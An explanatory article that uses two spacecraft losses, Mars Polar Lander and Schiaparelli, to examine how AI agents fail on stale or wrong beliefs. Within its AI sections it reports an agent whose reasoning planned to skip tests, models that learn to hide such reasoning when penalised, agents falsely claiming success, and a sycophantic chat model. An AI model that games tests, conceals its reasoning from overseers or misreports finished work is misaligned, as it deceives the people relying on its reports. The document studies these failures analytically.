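# What autonomous spacecraft losses reveal about edge-case failures in AI agents

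## How spacecraft act without human help, and what they share with AI agents

Onboard autonomy is a spacecraft's ability to choose and carry out actions without waiting for commands from Earth. Every spacecraft has some, since controllers cannot watch and steer it at every moment. Since 1999, space agencies and companies have lost several spacecraft because of actions their onboard software took. In some cases the software misread sensor data that were correct, or that engineers could later explain. In others it followed its specification (the written requirements for what it must do and when), but the specification was wrong. Investigators reconstructed these losses in detail and sometimes identified the missing line of code.

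An AI agent is a system built on a trained model that pursues a task by taking actions through tools, such as a web browser or a command line, with little or no human approval of each step. Like a spacecraft, an agent can act on a wrong picture of its situation. Spaceflight has decades of practice at finding the causes of failures, but when an AI agent fails in this way, outsiders seldom learn why. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) pointed out that AI incident databases depend on voluntary reports. Those reports usually lack the sensitive records, such as an agent's written reasoning, that would help to establish a cause.

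### Why a lander has to act alone

A Mars landing shows most clearly why spacecraft need autonomy. NASA's Perseverance rover entered the Martian atmosphere on 18 February 2021 at nearly 20,000 km/h and landed about seven minutes later. A radio signal from Mars took more than 11 minutes to reach Earth, according to *Perseverance Rover's Entry, Descent and Landing Profile* from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which built the rover. By the time controllers heard that the descent had begun, the rover had been on the ground for about four minutes. A command sent immediately in response would have reached Mars about 15 minutes after the landing.

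Other spacecraft also spend long periods out of contact with the ground. According to *Safe Agents in Space*, by Tran, Chien and colleagues, a satellite in low Earth orbit typically has eight contacts with the ground each day, and some deep-space missions have one a week or fewer. On most of these spacecraft, the standard response to a serious fault is safe mode, a reduced state that keeps power and communication going while the spacecraft waits for help. The current European standard, ECSS's *Space segment operability* (2025), requires that a spacecraft be able to stay in safe mode for much longer than ground controllers need to react. A lander can't wait in safe mode during its descent because it can't stop falling while engineers study the problem, so its software has to finish the descent with whatever data and rules it has.

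*Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Baker and Phillips, 2025) proposes a scale from 0 to 5. At Level 0, a spacecraft can only enter safe mode on its own. At Level 3, it acts on its own plans for handling faults, and at Level 5, it sets its own mission parameters while people check on it occasionally. Landers don't fit this scale well. Nobody on Earth can intervene during the descent, which resembles Level 5, but the lander only follows a sequence that engineers designed in advance.

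Autonomy on the Martian surface can be more flexible. For more than two years after landing, Perseverance followed a schedule that a ground team had fixed beforehand. An onboard planner took over in October 2023. It adjusts the schedule as the rover works, using current conditions and the time each activity actually took (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026, *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*).

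### Measure, estimate, decide, act

Onboard software runs in a loop. It takes measurements, uses them to estimate the spacecraft's situation, checks whether a condition holds, and acts if it does.

The central instrument during a landing is the inertial measurement unit (IMU), which measures rotation rate and acceleration. A program called a navigation filter adds up these readings over time to work out the spacecraft's position, speed and attitude (the direction it is pointing). The result is a state estimate, the system's best guess about its situation based on measurements and assumptions. Each estimate builds on the previous one, so an error in a single reading carries forward until another instrument corrects it. On Perseverance, a landing radar supplied corrections to position and velocity relative to the ground. *The Mars 2020 Perseverance Navigation Filter* (Casoliva, Brugarolas et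 al., 2021) reports that all the guidance and control programs took their information about the rover's motion from this one filter.

The computer can also receive a meaningless reading. ECSS gives the example of a gyroscope, an instrument that senses rotation, whose output is random when its power is off. The random output still looks like a reading, so software has to check that the gyroscope is on before using it, and someone has to have thought to write that check.

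*Mars Science Laboratory Entry, Descent, and Landing Triggers* (Kipp, San Martin and colleagues, 2007) lists the events that a Mars landing needs, such as opening the parachute and dropping the heat shield. The software must trigger each event within a narrow range of conditions, using an estimate of the spacecraft's state. Some triggers are "timed" and rely on predictions made before the flight, while others are "sensed" and use live instrument data.

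The parachute of Curiosity, the rover that landed on Mars in 2012, shows how much can depend on one such test. *On the Use of a Range Trigger for the Mars Science Laboratory* (Way, 2011) described the design before launch. The heat shield slows the vehicle from as much as 6 km/s to around 400 m/s, and the parachute then slows it to about 100 m/s. The vehicle has only one parachute, which opens once. If it opens while the vehicle is moving too fast, the extra load and heat may damage it, and it may partly collapse and re-inflate violently. If it opens too late, the vehicle may be too low to finish slowing down.

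The rule was short: when the estimated speed relative to the planet falls below a set value, about 464 m/s, open the parachute. But speed relative to the planet is only a stand-in for what matters to a parachute. Engineers had qualified the parachute system of the Viking landers, the ancestor of Curiosity's, for speeds between Mach 1.4 and Mach 2.1. The Mach number is

$$M = \frac{V_R + V_W}{c_s}$$

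where $V_R$ is the speed relative to the planet, $V_W$ the headwind and $c_s$ the local speed of sound. No earlier Mars mission had been able to measure $M$ directly. Viking used altitude from a radar as its stand-in, Mars Pathfinder used deceleration, and Phoenix used estimated speed, as Curiosity's designers also chose to do.

Suppose the speed of sound is 223 m/s, roughly the value in Way's simulations. The rule opens the parachute at 464 m/s whatever the wind, which means Mach 2.17 with a headwind of 20 m/s and Mach 1.99 with an equal tailwind. In the simulations, the speed at which the parachute opened had a standard deviation of only 3 m/s, yet in one descent in a hundred it still opened above Mach 2.22. Way did not treat Mach 2.1 as a hard limit, because parachute experts had very little flight data above it and disagreed about where the limit lay. The designers accepted that the software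 could follow its rule perfectly and still open the parachute outside the range that Viking's engineers had qualified.

### The same loop in an AI agent

Suppose an agent is fixing a bug in a program. It runs the program's tests, and the output is added as text to the model's context, which is everything the model can read at that moment: the instructions, the earlier steps and the tool results so far. The model writes out its reasoning, often called a chain of thought, about what might be wrong, and then issues a tool call, such as an edit to a file. The result of the edit comes back as more text. Ordinary code around the model, known as scaffolding, passes the text to the model and the model's commands to the tools.

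| Step | Mars lander | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | IMU and radar readings | Tool results and user messages |
| Estimate | Navigation filter | Context and written reasoning |
| Decide | Written rule, such as a speed threshold | The model's choice of next step |
| Act | Open the parachute, fire the thrusters | Tool call |

The main difference, shown in the third row, is that engineers write flight software mostly rule by rule, while an agent learns its behaviour from training on large amounts of data and feedback, so no line of code specifies when the agent will delete a file.

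From 2003, JPL ran an early spacecraft "agent" on the Earth-observing satellite EO-1. The program picked out events such as volcanic eruptions and retargeted the satellite to observe them. One of the satellite's cameras could overheat, so it could stay on for no longer than 19 minutes. Tran and colleagues took that limit from the satellite's operations document and enforced it in several layers. The planning program scheduled a switch-off in time, a second program monitored how long the camera had been on, and the basic flight software could shut the camera down if both failed. Anyone asking why the camera had switched off could find the rule and the document it came from.

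By contrast, OpenAI had no rule to look up when an April 2025 update made GPT-4o, one of its chat models, excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues recount that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which came to suspect a combination of training changes that had each looked beneficial on its own.

The parallel holds more closely for where errors occur. Ezell and colleagues sort an agent's errors into flaws of observation, understanding, decision-making and action, which nearly match the loop above. In one example, a coding agent fails to fix a bug because the scaffolding shows it only some of the error messages. The model may reason well about the messages it receives, but part of the measurement is missing. Agents can also take steps that are hard to undo. One agent with remote access to a user's computer made changes the user had not intended, and the computer became unusable.

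Spacecraft and AI agents differ most in how they store their estimates. A navigation filter produces numbers for position and speed that other programs read and engineers can check afterwards. An agent does not store its best guess in any single place. Its written reasoning is the nearest equivalent and is sometimes very informative. In one evaluation, an OpenAI agent's chain of thought contained an explicit plan to cheat by skipping the tests. But when developers penalise a model in training for such thoughts, it can learn to leave them out and misbehave anyway, according to research that Ezell and colleagues cite. An investigator therefore cannot read a transcript (the record of an agent's inputs, reasoning, tool calls and tool results) in quite the same way as an engineer reads telemetry (the measurements and status reports that a spacecraft sends home).

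### A language model plans a drive on Mars

Language models are already used in spacecraft operations, so far with people checking their work. The Perseverance rover drove 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres on 10 December, following routes planned by Claude, Anthropic's AI model. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) calls these the first AI-planned drives on another world.

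Rover drivers normally do this work by hand. They study images and slope data, then set waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, where the rover takes up new instructions. A mistake can strand a rover permanently, as happened in 2009 when Spirit drove into a sand trap. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, JPL's engineers prepared for the December drives by giving Claude data and experience from years of driving. Claude then analysed orbital images, planned a path in ten-metre segments, criticised and revised the plan, and wrote the commands in the rover's command language.

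The engineers then ran the commands through a "digital twin", a virtual replica of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables for the rover's projected position and for hazards. They also reviewed the route themselves. JPL describes the route as made "without the input of human route planners", which is true of the first draft, but Anthropic says the drivers changed it in places. In one narrow corridor, ground photographs that Claude had not seen showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly than the orbital images did, and the drivers divided that stretch of the route more finely than Claude had.

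The model had an incomplete measurement, and people with a better one corrected the plan before it was sent to the rover. They had time to do this because the rover was parked. During the drive, Perseverance's own navigation software steered around obstacles between the waypoints, because signals took about twenty minutes to arrive, too long for anyone to steer from Earth.

### Two kinds of cause

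When a spacecraft is lost, investigators distinguish the proximate cause from the root causes. The proximate cause is the event, together with the conditions just before it, that directly produced the loss and without which the loss would not have happened. A root cause is an underlying technical or organisational reason why that event could occur. The probable proximate cause of the loss of Mars Polar Lander in 1999 was that its software mistook a momentary false signal for touchdown and shut the engines off too early. The root causes would explain why the software had that flaw and why no test caught it.

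An inquiry can fail to find either kind of cause. Starliner, Boeing's crew capsule, had thruster failures on both of its uncrewed test flights and similar failures on its first flight with astronauts. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said that the earlier investigations had "stopped short of the proximate or the direct cause" and had accepted a fix or treated the problem as an unexplained anomaly. According to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap*, a later independent investigation identified three root causes. The first, an organisational one, was that NASA had supervised Boeing so loosely that it lacked the knowledge to certify the capsule with confidence.

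A mishap board is a group that an agency or company appoints to find out why a spacecraft was lost and recommend changes. NASA's investigating bodies include a safety specialist, a human factors specialist (an expert in how people make errors at work) and a non-voting official who makes sure the inquiry follows the agency's procedures.

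## A momentary false signal stored as fact: Mars Polar Lander

NASA sent Mars Polar Lander to spend 90 days near the Martian south pole studying the planet's climate history. Lockheed Martin Astronautics built it for JPL, which had asked for a lander at about half the cost of the earlier Mars Pathfinder. On 3 December 1999 the lander turned to enter the atmosphere. The turn pointed its antenna away from Earth, and the signal stopped, as planned. Controllers expected to hear from it again 36 minutes later, after touchdown, but heard nothing. Weeks of commands, radio searches and photographs from orbit turned up no trace of it.

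JPL appointed a board under John Casani to investigate the loss. The board's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (JPL, 2000) concluded that the lander was probably lost because the software that detected touchdown shut down the descent engines 40 metres above the ground.

Nobody observed this failure, because the lander sent no telemetry during its descent. The project had decided to spend money only on things that directly helped the lander to land safely. The board thought this choice defensible for the project but not for NASA's wider Mars programme, since the loss left no clues for the engineers of the next lander. The board had to work from the code and ground tests. It had "little doubt" about the probable cause, provided that the lander was still working properly when its final descent began. Casani (2000), in *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, called the evidence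 compelling but added that no flight data supported it, so he could not rule out the other causes that the board considered plausible.

### How the lander was meant to sense the ground

The lander unfolded its three legs at a height of about 1,500 metres, while still hanging from its parachute. Each leg carried a magnet and a Hall effect sensor, an electronic switch that responds to magnetic fields. When the foot touched the ground, the magnet would move relative to the sensor, weakening the field there and causing the sensor to signal touchdown.

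The computer had to stop the engines within about 50 milliseconds of contact, or their thrust could tip the lander over. It therefore acted as soon as any one of the three legs signaled touchdown. It read each leg's sensor every 10 milliseconds and required two touchdown readings in a row from the same leg.

JPL's board drew the program as a flow chart with six variables. In outline, for one leg and without the branch that handles read errors, it worked like this:

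```
START   (once, about 12 minutes before the lander reaches 40 m)
    IndicatorHealth  = GOOD
    IndicatorState   = FALSE
    EventEnabled     = DISABLED
    TouchdownMonitor = STARTED

EXECUTE (every 10 ms while TouchdownMonitor = STARTED)
    LastTouchdownIndicator    = CurrentTouchdownIndicator
    CurrentTouchdownIndicator = new sensor reading
    [IndicatorState = FALSE]      <-- missing from Mars Polar Lander
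    if LastTouchdownIndicator = TRUE
       and CurrentTouchdownIndicator = TRUE:
           IndicatorState = TRUE
    if IndicatorState = TRUE
       and IndicatorHealth = GOOD
       and EventEnabled = ENABLED:
           shut down the engines
           TouchdownMonitor = NOT-STARTED

ENABLE  (once, when the radar detects a height of 40 m)
    if LastTouchdownIndicator = TRUE
       and CurrentTouchdownIndicator = TRUE:
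           IndicatorHealth = FAILED
    EventEnabled = ENABLED
```

`LastTouchdownIndicator` and `CurrentTouchdownIndicator` hold the two latest readings from a leg. `IndicatorState` holds the conclusion, based on those readings, that the leg is on the ground. `EventEnabled` prevents the leg signals from shutting off the engines until the lander is down to 40 metres.

In the version that flew, one statement could change `IndicatorState` from FALSE to TRUE, and after START no statement could change it back.

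### How the false signal survived to 40 metres

The jolt of a leg unfolding could make its sensor signal touchdown for a few milliseconds. If the signal lasted for two readings, the program set that leg's `IndicatorState` to TRUE. This had no immediate effect because the gate was still closed.

According to the board's timeline, the legs finished unfolding 4 minutes 13 seconds after the lander entered the atmosphere, and it reached 40 metres at about 5 minutes 16 seconds. In those 63 seconds, the computer would have read each sensor some 6,300 times. Once the jolt had died away, each reading correctly showed no touchdown. The computer replaced the two stored readings with new ones but left `IndicatorState` unchanged.

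At 40 metres, the program tested the health of each sensor before enabling engine shutdown. A sensor that signalled touchdown at that height had to be faulty, so the program would mark it as failed and ignore it. But the false signal had ended a minute earlier, so the sensor was now reading correctly and passed the test. Once shutdown was enabled, all three conditions for it were true, and the next pass through the program would have stopped the engines.

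The test checked the sensor, but the error was in a conclusion the program had stored a minute earlier. When the test ran, the computer held two contradictory values for the same leg: the latest reading was FALSE and `IndicatorState` was TRUE. A consistency check that compared the two before acting would have exposed the problem. A sensor stuck permanently on would have done less harm than one that recovered. When the engineers tested the software with a stuck sensor, it ignored that sensor and shut the engines down correctly when another leg touched the ground, which gave them some confidence in the design.

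Engineers fixed the bug in the software of the lander planned for 2001 by adding one line, shown in brackets above. The line resets `IndicatorState` to FALSE before each comparison, so the result always depends on the latest two readings. It would have cleared the false touchdown at the first reading after the jolt ended, about a minute before the gate opened.

Without it, the lander would have fallen the last 40 metres. It was descending at about 13 m/s when it reached that height, and gravity on Mars is 3.71 m/s², so it would have hit the ground at

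$$v = \sqrt{13^2 + 2 \times 3.71 \times 40} \approx 21.6 \text{ m/s}$$

after a fall of 2.3 seconds. The board's report gives 22 m/s in one place and about 20 m/s in another. The planned touchdown speed, according to Casani, was 2.4 m/s. The lander would have struck at nine times that speed, with about 80 times the energy.

### How likely the legs were to trigger a shutdown

A false signal could do harm only if it lasted long enough to cover two readings. One shorter than 10 milliseconds could never do so, and one of 20 milliseconds or more always would.

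Between those limits it was a matter of timing. Let the signal last $d$ milliseconds, and let the first reading within it come $u$ milliseconds after it starts. If the unfolding of the legs is not synchronised with the computer's clock, $u$ is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 10. The next reading comes at $u + 10$ and falls within the signal only if $u < d - 10$. The chance of two touchdown readings is therefore

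$$P = \frac{d - 10}{10} \quad \text{for } 10 \le d \le 20$$

Engineers had measured these signals on a development model and on the lander's own legs, and found mean durations from 5 to 33 milliseconds. In most of those tests, the signals would have caused an early shutdown. But the development model's legs had been unfolded many times, and JPL's board suspected that they no longer behaved like the lander's, which unfolded for only the third time at Mars. For a closer match, engineers unfolded the legs of the 2001 lander twice in a vacuum chamber at Martian temperatures.

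| Test | Leg position | Length of false signal | Chance of two readings | Board's analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0° | 12 ms | 20% | Not named as a trigger |
| First | 120° | 26.5 ms | 100% | Early shutdown |
| First | 240° | 7.3 ms | 0% | Not named as a trigger |
| Second | 0° | 16 ms | 60% | Early shutdown |
| Second | 120° | 12 ms | 20% | Not named as a trigger |
| Second | 240° | 25 ms | 100% | Early shutdown |

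Both the formula and the board's findings indicate that both tests would have ended in a shutdown, since one leg was enough and each test had a leg whose signal lasted more than 20 milliseconds. The board also listed the 16-millisecond signal as a trigger, although by its own sampling rule a signal of that length would cover two readings only six times in ten. The board may have used the actual timing of the readings in that test, but it did not explain why it listed the signal.

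Six measurements are too few for a firm probability, but the average chance across them is one half. If each of the three legs independently had that chance of storing a false touchdown, the chance that at least one did so would be seven in eight. Casani, who also had the earlier test results, told Congress that such an error was "almost a certainty".

Requiring more consecutive readings would have been a difficult fix. A 33-millisecond signal can cover four readings, so the program would have needed five to reject it. Five readings can take up to 50 milliseconds after a real touchdown, which was all the time the computer had to stop the engines. The program needed to discard the touchdown signal it had stored during leg deployment.

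### The requirement that never reached the programmers

The project's system requirements, which covered the lander as a whole, prohibited using the touchdown sensor data too early. A change document from September 1996 required the computer to sample the sensors 100 times a second, starting before the lander entered the atmosphere, but not to start using the readings until the lander was 12 metres above the surface. The project later changed the 12 metres to 40.

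Engineers copied everything in the change document into the more detailed software requirements except the sentence about when the software could start using the data. The requirement for detecting touchdown specified only two consecutive readings from a good sensor, without saying how recent they had to be, so the program met it even when its two readings were a minute old.

The project required a steady processor load because sudden changes in load had caused trouble on other missions. The computer therefore began reading the sensors before entry, so that it would have no new task to start at 40 metres. This meant that it was also reading them while the legs unfolded. The board concluded that, in hindsight, the project should not have sampled the sensors before 40 metres, by which time the false signals would have been over.

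The lost sentence might not have saved the lander even if the programmers had received it. It was meant to guard against every kind of sensor fault, including brief false signals, but it mentioned none of them and did not define "use". The program did wait until 40 metres before letting the sensors stop the engines, and a programmer could reasonably have thought that this was what the sentence required. The failure came from an earlier use of the sensor data, when the program stored a conclusion based on two readings. JPL's board wrote that a test of the lost sentence could have caught the error, whereas a test of an explicit requirement to withstand the false signals would have caught it.

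Some members of the project already knew about the signals. A leg test on 16 June 1997 had shown one, but nobody recognised its importance. Two weeks later, engineers reviewed the touchdown code together without considering the signal, and the engineer responsible for the sensors was not there. The board suspected that the mechanical team had not passed on its results in time, and that even a systems engineer who knew of them might have assumed the 40-metre rule dealt with the problem.

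A better chance to find the flaw came on 4 June 1998, when technicians unfolded the legs on the assembled spacecraft with the touchdown software running. The software registered nothing, even when they pushed up on the footpads to imitate a landing, because the sensors had been wired incorrectly due to an error in a drawing. The technicians corrected the wiring and pushed on the footpads again, and the software detected a touchdown. But they did not repeat the leg deployment, the step that could have produced the false signal. NASA's lessons-learned entry *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss (1998)* (2001) advises engineers to rerun a test after correcting a fault in it unless they have a clear reason not to.

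The last warning came just before the landing. After losing Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999, JPL asked a team of more than 50 senior experts to list the ways Mars Polar Lander's descent could fail. The list included a false trigger of the touchdown sensors. According to JPL, the team had no concerns after Lockheed Martin described how it had designed and tested the software. The team's final report is dated 1 December, two days before the landing.

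The flaw was discovered by accident during a test of the 2001 lander. An engineer pressed the touchdown simulation button too early, noticed the mistake and let go. He was surprised when the software later shut the engines down before the simulated landing. His brief press had produced the same false touchdown signal as a jolting leg.

### Agents that stop too early

The loss of Mars Polar Lander fits a pattern in which a system stores a conclusion based on a measurement, then acts on it without measuring again after the measured condition has ended. The lander had stored the conclusion that its task was over.

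AI agents also often conclude wrongly that they have finished. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined systems in which several language models work together on a task, and sorted their failures into 14 types. Premature termination, or stopping before the task was complete, made up 6.2% of the failures. Missing or incomplete checks made up 8.2%, and checks that wrongly approved faulty work made up 9.1%. The models in that study are now old.

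Newer work finds the problem in single agents too. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied "false success", in which an agent says it has completed a task but the records show otherwise. For example, an airline agent might tell a customer that a refund is coming when the database has no record of one. Advani examined 1,730 failed attempts at simulated customer service by eight model families, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In airline and retail tasks, between 45% and 48% of the failures were false successes. Across all tasks, the share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before answering. In the written reasoning from its failed attempts, Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to argue that an action must have worked, without checking.

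The comparison with the lander is loose because an agent may announce success with no evidence, whereas the lander's software based its conclusion on two real sensor readings, and engineers could trace each step from those readings to the shutdown. Advani also studied coding agents working with everyday apps and found that false successes typically came after the agent had looked up information several times and changed nothing. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) describes agents in simulated physical environments that reported success after making no progress. Their behaviour alone could not show whether they had misjudged the situation or used the report as a way to end the task. Only a misjudgement would resemble the lander's mistake.

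One remedy is to take the decision to stop away from the language model. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies the taxonomy by Cemri and colleagues to agents that investigate, and proposes that ordinary code track the task's state, verify the results and decide when the task is over. This makes the decision easier to inspect but does not guarantee that it is correct, since ordinary code also made Mars Polar Lander's decision to stop.

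An independent check of the result may help more. In telephone-support tasks, where the simulated customer could also check the state of the system, Advani found that only 3% of failures were false successes. This evidence is thin because it comes from a single type of task with 15 such cases, and that type may have differed from the others in further ways. Other language models that only read the transcript were poor judges. The best one scored 0.64 at telling false successes from real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The judges tended to take confident wording as a sign that the agent had done the work.

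### Agents that act on old notes

An agent resembles the lander more closely when it writes down a conclusion and relies on it later. Many agents keep notes in a memory file that they read again in later sessions. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes agents that learned to build towers of blocks in this way. One had written a false note that placing blocks did not stack them reliably and that it should throw them instead. When the researchers erased every mention of this from the file, the agent built significantly taller towers. The lander's missing line of code would have done roughly the same for the lander by clearing the stored false signal.

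An agent's false conclusion may be harder to erase, because it can be stored in several places. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro played a Pokémon game, it wrongly concluded that it needed an item called the TEA to progress, and spent many hours looking for it. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the model, calls the worst cases of this kind "context poisoning", in which false information about the game spread through the agent's goals and its summaries of earlier play, and could take a very long time to undo.

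Setting `IndicatorState` to FALSE overwrites the old value, but telling a language model that something is no longer true only adds text to its context. The old evidence is still there, along with any answer the model has already based on it. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) points out that a logic program can delete a withdrawn premise and recompute what follows, whereas a language model has to disregard words that are still in front of it.

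Models can also act on old information even when they have newer information. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with long records of conversations. In one example, a user mentions cycling to work every day and, months later, a broken leg. The assistant should then stop suggesting bicycle commutes, even though the user never said they had stopped cycling. The best system tested handled 55.2% of such questions correctly. Systems often found the newer information but failed to apply it. Similarly, at 40 metres, the lander's computer had a correct reading in one variable and an outdated conclusion in another.

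Outdated notes are most dangerous when an agent acts on them. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (Ren and Zhang, 2026) presents a set of tasks in which the agent's surroundings change between sessions without notice. An agent might look up a friend's payment account from a phone number, send money and save the account details. If the number later passes to someone else and the user asks for another payment to it, the agent relies on its note and pays the wrong person. After such changes, agents that reused their notes took 143 irreversible actions on the wrong target, compared with one by agents that had no memory and had to work everything out afresh each time.

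These notes were true when the agent wrote them, while the lander's touchdown signal was false from the start, but the remedy in both cases is to check again before acting. The lander's software could have recomputed its result from new readings every 10 milliseconds with almost no extra computation. An agent that redoes all its work each time loses the benefit of memory, so Ren and Zhang's system rechecks only part of it. The system saves each note with the facts that justified it, such as which account belongs to the phone number, and looks those facts up again before using the note. This check reduced wrong-target actions from 143 to one. The agents also completed slightly more tasks after a change than agents without memory did, at about a quarter less cost per success.

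The method protects only against changes in the facts it looks up. If the agent's note records which item in a long list ranks first, the version with fewer lookups rechecks only the few items that were at the top when the agent wrote the note. If another item has since moved into first place, the check passes and the agent acts on an outdated answer. The lander's sensor similarly passed a health test that did not check `IndicatorState`.

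## A measurement beyond the sensor's limit: Schiaparelli

The European Space Agency (ESA) sent the test lander Schiaparelli to Mars to demonstrate a landing before a rover mission planned for 2020. It crashed on 19 October 2016. Near the end of the descent, its software calculated that the lander was below the ground and shut off the thrusters, when it was actually about 3.7 km above the surface. Investigators found no fault in the instruments that supplied the data for this calculation.

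Unlike Mars Polar Lander, Schiaparelli transmitted telemetry on its way down. The link carried only 8 kilobits per second, and the lander never sent the fuller record it was storing for after touchdown, but investigators had enough data to follow the failure from one event to the next. ESA's inspector general, Toni Tolker-Nielsen, chaired the inquiry board, and Tolker-Nielsen (2017), in *ExoMars 2016*, gave this timeline:

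| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:42:22 | Lander detects the Martian atmosphere |
| 14:45:23 | Parachute deploys; within about two seconds, the rotation exceeds the IMU's range |
| 14:46:03 | Front heat shield drops away |
| 14:46:19 | Radar switches on |
| 14:46:46 | Software starts using the radar despite a failed consistency check |
| 14:46:49 | Parachute and back shell separate |
| 14:46:51 | Thrusters start firing |
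| 14:46:54 | Thrusters stop at about 3.7 km |
| 14:47:28 | Lander hits the ground at about 150 m/s |

The landing should have come at 14:48:05, after the thrusters had fired for 30 seconds, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*.

### How the attitude estimate went wrong by 165 degrees

Schiaparelli computed its attitude from the rotation readings of a single IMU. Ball, Blancquaert and colleagues (2022) explain in *The ExoMars Schiaparelli Entry, Descent and Landing Demonstrator Module (EDM) System Design* that it had almost no backup equipment.

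The parachute opened at about twice the speed of sound, and the lander began to swing back and forth about 2.5 times a second. The board concluded that pulsing of the canopy, which the project's simulations had left out, was enough to explain how violent the motion was. For a moment the lander rotated faster than the IMU could measure, which saturated the instrument. A saturated instrument can only show its maximum, as a kitchen scale that goes up to 5 kg shows 5 kg under any heavier load.

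The IMU set a flag to mark the saturation. While the flag was set, the navigation software assumed that the lander was rotating at the maximum measurable rate. That is a fair approximation while the lander is rotating about that fast, and the project expected the flag to last only 15 milliseconds. In flight, the saturation reading persisted for about one second, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016). During that second, the lander swung back and forth more than twice, while the software added up a fast rotation in a single direction.

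The resulting error is the difference between the assumed and the real rotation, added up over the time $T$ that the flag lasts:

$$\Delta\theta = \int_0^T \left(\omega_{\max} - \omega(t)\right)dt$$

Here $\omega_{\max}$ is the IMU's limit and $\omega(t)$ the real rotation rate. Over a whole second the real swings largely cancel out, which leaves an error of roughly $\omega_{\max}T$. Aboudan, Colombatti and colleagues (2018), in *ExoMars 2016 Schiaparelli Module Trajectory and Atmospheric Profiles Reconstruction*, give the limit as about 187.5 degrees per second. A flag of 15 milliseconds would therefore have produced an error of no more than about

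$$187.5 \times 0.015 \approx 2.8^\circ$$

whereas a flag of one second gives

$$187.5 \times 1 \approx 188^\circ$$

The board put the actual error at about 165 degrees. Either the lander's real rotation during that second or a flag that lasted slightly less than a second would explain the difference.

The swinging soon died down, and the lander descended normally, tilting by only a few degrees. The IMU was again measuring within its range. But the earlier error remained in the estimate of the lander's orientation, which was still almost upside down.

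### A negative altitude

The radar measured the distance to the ground along its beam, known as the slant range. To convert this into altitude, the software used the angle $\alpha$ between the beam and the vertical:

$$h = s\cos\alpha$$

At 14:46:38 the radar's central beam measured 4,764 m. The lander was hanging within 5 degrees of the vertical, and Aboudan and colleagues later calculated that it was 4,756 m above the ground. With an estimated angle of 165 degrees, the same range gives

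$$h = 4{,}764 \times \cos 165^\circ \approx -4{,}600 \text{ m}$$

or 4.6 km underground. The formula also reversed the lander's apparent direction of travel. As the lander fell and the range shortened, the computed altitude rose towards zero.

For a lander hanging straight down, an error of 2.8 degrees would have made the computed altitude only about 6 m too low. Any error above 90 degrees makes the cosine negative, and at 187.5 degrees per second the software could accumulate an error that large in about half a second of saturation.

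### A check that could not change the outcome

Before relying on the radar, the software checked whether the changes in speed and altitude measured by the radar matched those from the IMU. They didn't match for more than five seconds, and then the software started using the radar anyway.

The designers chose this rule because Schiaparelli could not land without its radar, so if the check failed, using a doubtful radar was better than certain loss. But the rule allowed only for errors in the radar, while the altitude depended on both the radar range and the estimated attitude. The radar was right, and the software had no test for the attitude.

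The design also allowed the check only to delay the software's use of the radar. The software used the radar at once if the check passed and five seconds later if it failed, so although the lander detected the contradiction that was about to destroy it, it could only wait.

The radar echoes were evidence against the attitude estimate. The radar was on the underside of the lander, so a 165-degree tilt would have pointed it at the sky. Since the radar was receiving clear echoes from the ground, the board called the estimated attitude "clearly impossible".

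### Why the thrusters stopped after three seconds

After accepting the negative altitude, the software took eight seconds to end the landing. It was programmed to release the parachute below a certain altitude, and minus several kilometres met that condition. It then started the thrusters and began testing whether to turn them off.

That test used the lander's energy, which combines its altitude and its speed. For each kilogram of the lander,

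$$\frac{E}{m} = gh + \frac{v^2}{2}$$

where $g$ is Martian gravity. A lander that is low and slow has little energy, so the software turned the thrusters off when the energy fell below a set threshold. The board's public report does not give the threshold, but Ball and colleagues report that the thrusters were due to stop 1.8 m above the ground, where $gh$ is only about 7 J/kg.

The radar data put the speed under the parachute at about 79 m/s. At that speed and a true altitude of 3.7 km, the energy was

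$$3.71 \times 3{,}700 + \frac{79^2}{2} \approx 16{,}800 \text{ J/kg}$$

At an estimated angle of 165 degrees, the computed altitude was about −3,570 m, which gives

$$3.71 \times (-3{,}570) + \frac{79^2}{2} \approx -10{,}100 \text{ J/kg}$$

The test therefore passed immediately. The lander would have had to be falling at more than 160 m/s, twice its real speed, even to bring the sum back to zero. The thrusters fired for three seconds only because their control software did not allow a shorter burn. The lander then entered its surface mode and began turning on its instruments while it was still falling.

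### Four root causes and a harmless bug

The board first asked whether the IMU had malfunctioned. Engineers tested it under similar conditions and it behaved normally. The flight data also showed that the lander had rotated as fast as the gyroscopes measured. The IMU was not at the lander's centre of gravity, so its accelerometers registered the swinging too, and the rotation rates calculated from them matched the gyroscopes' readings.

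The board named four root causes:

1. The project's model of the parachute was not conservative enough, so engineers expected much gentler motion.
2. The saturation flag lasted too long, and the navigation software handled saturation badly.
3. The project did too little to make the design robust and to plan for faults.
4. The project managed its subcontractors poorly and accepted the IMU without recording how long the flag lasted.

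The figure of 15 milliseconds was an untested assumption. Engineers did not measure the flag's duration when they accepted the IMU, and they never tested the unit in saturation after delivery. The main contractor, Thales Alenia Space Italy, wrote the mathematical model of the IMU used in simulations. The board thought the IMU's supplier should have written this model, or at least validated it.

The board also described pressures behind these decisions. The project was constantly short of money and dropped its plans for backup electronics partway through. Launch opportunities for Mars come only every 26 months, and the board wrote that the rush to meet the one in 2016 "opened the door for undue shortcuts" in how the lander handled faults.

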